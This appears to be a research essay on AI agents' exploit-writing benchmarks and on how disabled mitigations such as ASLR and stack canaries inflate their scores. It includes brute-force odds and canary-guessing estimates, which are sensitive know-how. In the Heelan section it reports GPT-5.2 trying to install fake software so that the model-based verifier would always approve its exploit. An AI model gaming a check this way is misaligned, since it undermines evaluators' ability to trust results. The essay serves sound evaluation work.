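Wijayadi and colleagues describe a case in which a stack canary blocked an exploit. GPT-5.6 had exploited a stack overflow in the original version of a networking program. In the rebuilt version, the overflow still occurred, but the program stopped at the canary check. Every overwrite the agent could find either hit the canary or changed only unused space. ASLR contributed little to that failure, so removing it would probably not have helped.

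Canaries probably explain only a minority of the lost exploits, though, because many memory bugs don't involve the stack. Of the 20 targets that GPT-5.6 exploited in CyberBinGym's main run, only four came from the family of bugs that includes stack overflows. This count is a rough guide, because the agent sometimes exploited a different bug from the one the task was labelled for.

The single re-runs also inflate the estimate. If Mythos Preview's true count with mitigations on were 40, one bad machine out of five would raise the measured count to 53.4, an increase of a third instead of two thirds. An agent may waste time on an unneeded address leak if it hasn't detected that ASLR is off.

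Mythos Preview lost 82 userspace successes when the mitigations were turned on. If half of those losses were due to canaries or an unlucky re-run, missing ASLR on 20 percent of the targets would raise the score from 25 to about 33. The true proportion is unknown but would not be hard to measure, because ExploitGym has separate switches for canaries and for ASLR with PIE. At GPT-5.5's average cost of about $35 per task, running its 71 solved userspace tasks three times with all mitigations on and three times with only ASLR off would cost about $15,000.

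The published figures for V8 and the kernel are even weaker evidence about ASLR. The V8 heap sandbox is part of the build, so it would remain if the host lost ASLR. Restricting user namespaces can prevent an attacker from reaching a kernel bug at all, whereas a predictable kernel address only makes a reachable bug easier to exploit.

### Fewer random bits and more attempts

A partial loss of randomness matters only if the agent can make enough guesses to benefit from it. Suppose an exploit needs one address with *b* random bits, and the target gets a new layout after each failed attempt. The chance of at least one correct guess in *k* attempts is:

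1 − (1 − 2^-*b*)^*k*

The table applies this to 100 attempts, to one attempt per second for two hours, and to 20 per second for two hours.

| Random bits | Where this occurs | 100 attempts | 7,200 attempts | 144,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32-bit x86, kernel default | 32% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | 32-bit x86, maximum | 0.15% | 10% | 89% |
| 19 | 64-bit x86, large library on affected kernels | 0.02% | 1.4% | 24% |
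| 28 | 64-bit x86, kernel default | 0.00004% | 0.003% | 0.05% |

A 32-bit target with 8 random bits is almost unprotected in a two-hour test if the agent may restart it as often as it likes. Using 16 bits helps considerably, unless the target restarts very quickly. For a 64-bit target, the alignment fault makes a correct guess about 512 times as likely, but the chance stays small at one attempt per second.

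An evaluator can estimate the effect on a score by assuming that 41 of Mythos Preview's 82 lost exploits failed only because the agent lacked one address. If the agent guessed once per second for two hours, it would gain all 41 with 8 random bits, fewer than one on average with 19, and practically none with 28. If the harness allowed only 100 attempts, the agent would gain about 13 with 8 bits. Limiting resets therefore reduces how much guessing inflates scores on 32-bit targets, even if the evaluator can't increase the targets' entropy.

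Agents do retry exploits in practice. One of the two exploits that survived the hardening in CyberBinGym opened many connections until the addresses that were still uncertain happened to match the ones it used. Guessing only the low bits of an address, as some ExploitGym agents did, takes far fewer attempts. With four unknown bits, an exploit has a 96 percent chance of working within 50 attempts.

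The same reasoning applies to canaries when a fork server or snapshot reuses one value. GPT-5.6 reported that it couldn't work out the networking program's canary one byte at a time because the value changed with each new connection. If the canary had stayed the same and there had been a reliable way to tell whether each guess was right, finding its seven unknown bytes would have taken about 900 attempts on average, or 15 minutes at one attempt per second.

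### How often the address leak stops an agent

Missing ASLR helps an agent most when it can trigger a bug but can't find an address to use. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 on 28 challenges from recent security competitions, with up to three one-hour attempts at each. To find where agents got stuck this way, two experienced evaluators read the logs of failed runs and identified the last stage the agent had completed.

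| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered the bug | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| Gained useful control over memory | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 | 16 |

The largest drop for both agents comes at the address leak. In one example, GPT-5.3 gained control of where a program would jump next but had no valid address to send it to, because it had skipped the leak. The program crashed, and the agent ran out of time while redesigning its exploit.

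These figures give a rough estimate of what the agents would have scored without ASLR. Opus 4.6 solved 11 of the 15 challenges in which it leaked an address, and GPT-5.3 solved 16 of 18. At those rates, they would have solved about 19 and 23 of the 26 challenges whose bugs they could trigger. Their scores would have risen by factors of roughly 1.7 and 1.4, much less than in ExploitGym.

Even that estimate is probably too high, because the challenges in which an agent found no leak were probably harder in other ways too. In some heap challenges, triggering the bug damaged the records the program uses to manage memory, which made every later step unreliable. Removing ASLR would not have repaired those records. Fujiwara and colleagues didn't run the challenges without ASLR, so their data can't separate its effect from these other difficulties.

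Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that ASLR and PIE remain effective barriers even when agents have more time, but their follow-up tests only partly support this. With two hours per attempt instead of one, the agents solved 16 and 23 challenges, up from 11 and 16, but still solved none of the hardest heap and kernel challenges. Giving the agents logs of their own failed attempts at eight of the hardest challenges raised their success rate per attempt from 2 to 26 percent.

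Many of the runs that failed at the one-hour limit would therefore have succeeded with more time. Running without ASLR saves an agent time, so it should inflate scores more when the limit is short. But a longer limit would not help every model equally. In ExploitGym's six-hour runs, which had the mitigations off, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours.

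### A target on which every scenario had ASLR

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a test in which address randomization (ASLR) stopped neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.5. Heelan asked agents using these models to exploit a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, in six scenarios with different goals and protections. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus 4.5 solved four. According to Heelan's technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, ASLR and NX were on in every scenario, and Opus 4.5 did not attempt the hardest one.

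That scenario combined ASLR and NX with full RELRO, a hardware shadow stack and a filter that kept the program from starting a shell. It also used control-flow integrity, which checks that a function pointer leads to a function of the expected type. GPT-5.2 needed just over three hours and 50 million tokens, which cost about $50. Most of the other scenarios took less than an hour.

The type of bug explains much of the contrast with ExploitGym. Both models used the bug to read and change memory throughout the process, so they could look up the addresses that ASLR was meant to hide. ASLR makes such a bug harder to exploit but seldom prevents it. Missing ASLR would therefore inflate scores only a little on a benchmark of such bugs, but might inflate them a great deal on a benchmark of bugs that only allow writing to memory.

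GPT-5.2 solved every scenario, so its result could not have been higher without ASLR. But a scenario counted as solved if any run succeeded, and Heelan generally ran ten agents per model. Missing ASLR could still have raised the share of successful runs or reduced the time and tokens they used. An evaluator who reports the time or tokens an exploit takes should therefore check ASLR even on tasks that the model nearly always solves.

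Heelan cautions that QuickJS has less than a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. He also cautions that the exploits relied on known gaps in the protections, as human attackers' exploits usually do, and did not provide a general way to defeat any protection. According to the write-up, ten runs are too few to rank the two models.

One scenario prohibited hardcoded offsets, so the exploit had to find everything it needed at run time. The verification script used Opus 4.5 to check for violations. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to install a fake version of the software that the script used to contact Opus 4.5, one that would always return a favorable answer. A check for hardcoded offsets should therefore run where the agent cannot change it.

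### Whether better models make the distortion smaller

In ExploitGym's userspace tasks, turning the mitigations off added more successes for stronger models but multiplied their totals by less. GPT-5.4's total rose by 36, to 19 times what it was with mitigations on, while Mythos Preview's rose by 82, to about four times.

A missing protection changes the result only on tasks that an agent can solve without the protection but not with it. A weak agent has few such tasks because it fails most tasks either way. The number can grow as the agent improves, and should shrink only once the agent starts to solve most of the protected tasks too. Checking that protections are active therefore doesn't necessarily become less important as models improve.

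Recent models succeed much more often against protected targets. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on ExploitBench, the V8 benchmark, with ASLR, canaries and the heap sandbox enabled. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Claude Mythos 5 produced 132. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

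*Aftershock* (2026) describes agents that also succeeded on Android, using bugs in the Linux kernel to gain elevated privileges. The usual production defenses were on, including a randomized kernel address, control-flow integrity and a system call filter. The agents had to get around these protections, which would have stopped most of the models in ExploitGym.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an attempt to exploit a hardened Linux kernel in which an AI agent needed human experts at critical steps. The agent tried well-known techniques that didn't suit the way the kernel had allocated its memory, and it made progress after an expert explained the mismatch. The paper contrasts this with an earlier report of an AI exploiting FreeBSD, which, according to the paper, ships without canaries or kernel address randomization by default. Both may be fair tests of the systems as people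 use them, but the FreeBSD result is little evidence about whether an agent can overcome those two protections.

None of these studies ran the same tasks with the mitigations off, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. The newest comparison with mitigations both on and off is CyberBinGym's, from November 2026. GPT-5.6 kept only 10 percent of its exploits with mitigations on, less than GPT-5.5 kept on ExploitGym's userspace tasks. This doesn't show that the newer model handles mitigations worse, because CyberBinGym withholds the source code, its rebuilt programs had more protections than ExploitGym's, and many of the lost exploits might have failed on a second run anyway.

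### Scores with an unclear mitigation setting

Reports do not always state which mitigations were on, so a reader can misjudge a score even if every protection worked as intended. Anthropic's card explains that ExploitGym can run with mitigations enabled or disabled but doesn't say directly which setting produced its results. According to the caption, the evaluation ran with "our default security mitigations turned off". The same words appear under a test of simulated network attacks, which suggests that they refer to the safeguards on Claude rather than to ASLR and canaries in the targets.

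Across all three domains, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks with the targets' mitigations off and 45 with them on. Anthropic's version of the benchmark has 869 tasks instead of the original 898, so its results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives a better indication. It describes ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym partly because "more defensive protections, such as the V8 sandbox, remain enabled". This implies that OpenAI ran ExploitGym with fewer protections, though OpenAI doesn't list them. OpenAI used its own implementations of both benchmarks in what it calls security-hardened environments, but that term refers to how well the environment contains the agent, not to whether the target had ASLR.

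Other evaluators state which protections were missing. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6's Firefox exploit works only in a test environment that intentionally removes some of a modern browser's security features. Anthropic's later Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox. Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 trials there, but the card's description makes clear that this is not a success rate against the complete browser.

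Errors in these scores can also spread to rankings that combine several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relies on a cyber capability index that includes ExploitGym and ExploitBench. If one laboratory's ExploitGym targets had lost their protections, its models could move up that index, and someone who saw only the combined score could not trace the rise to a kernel setting.
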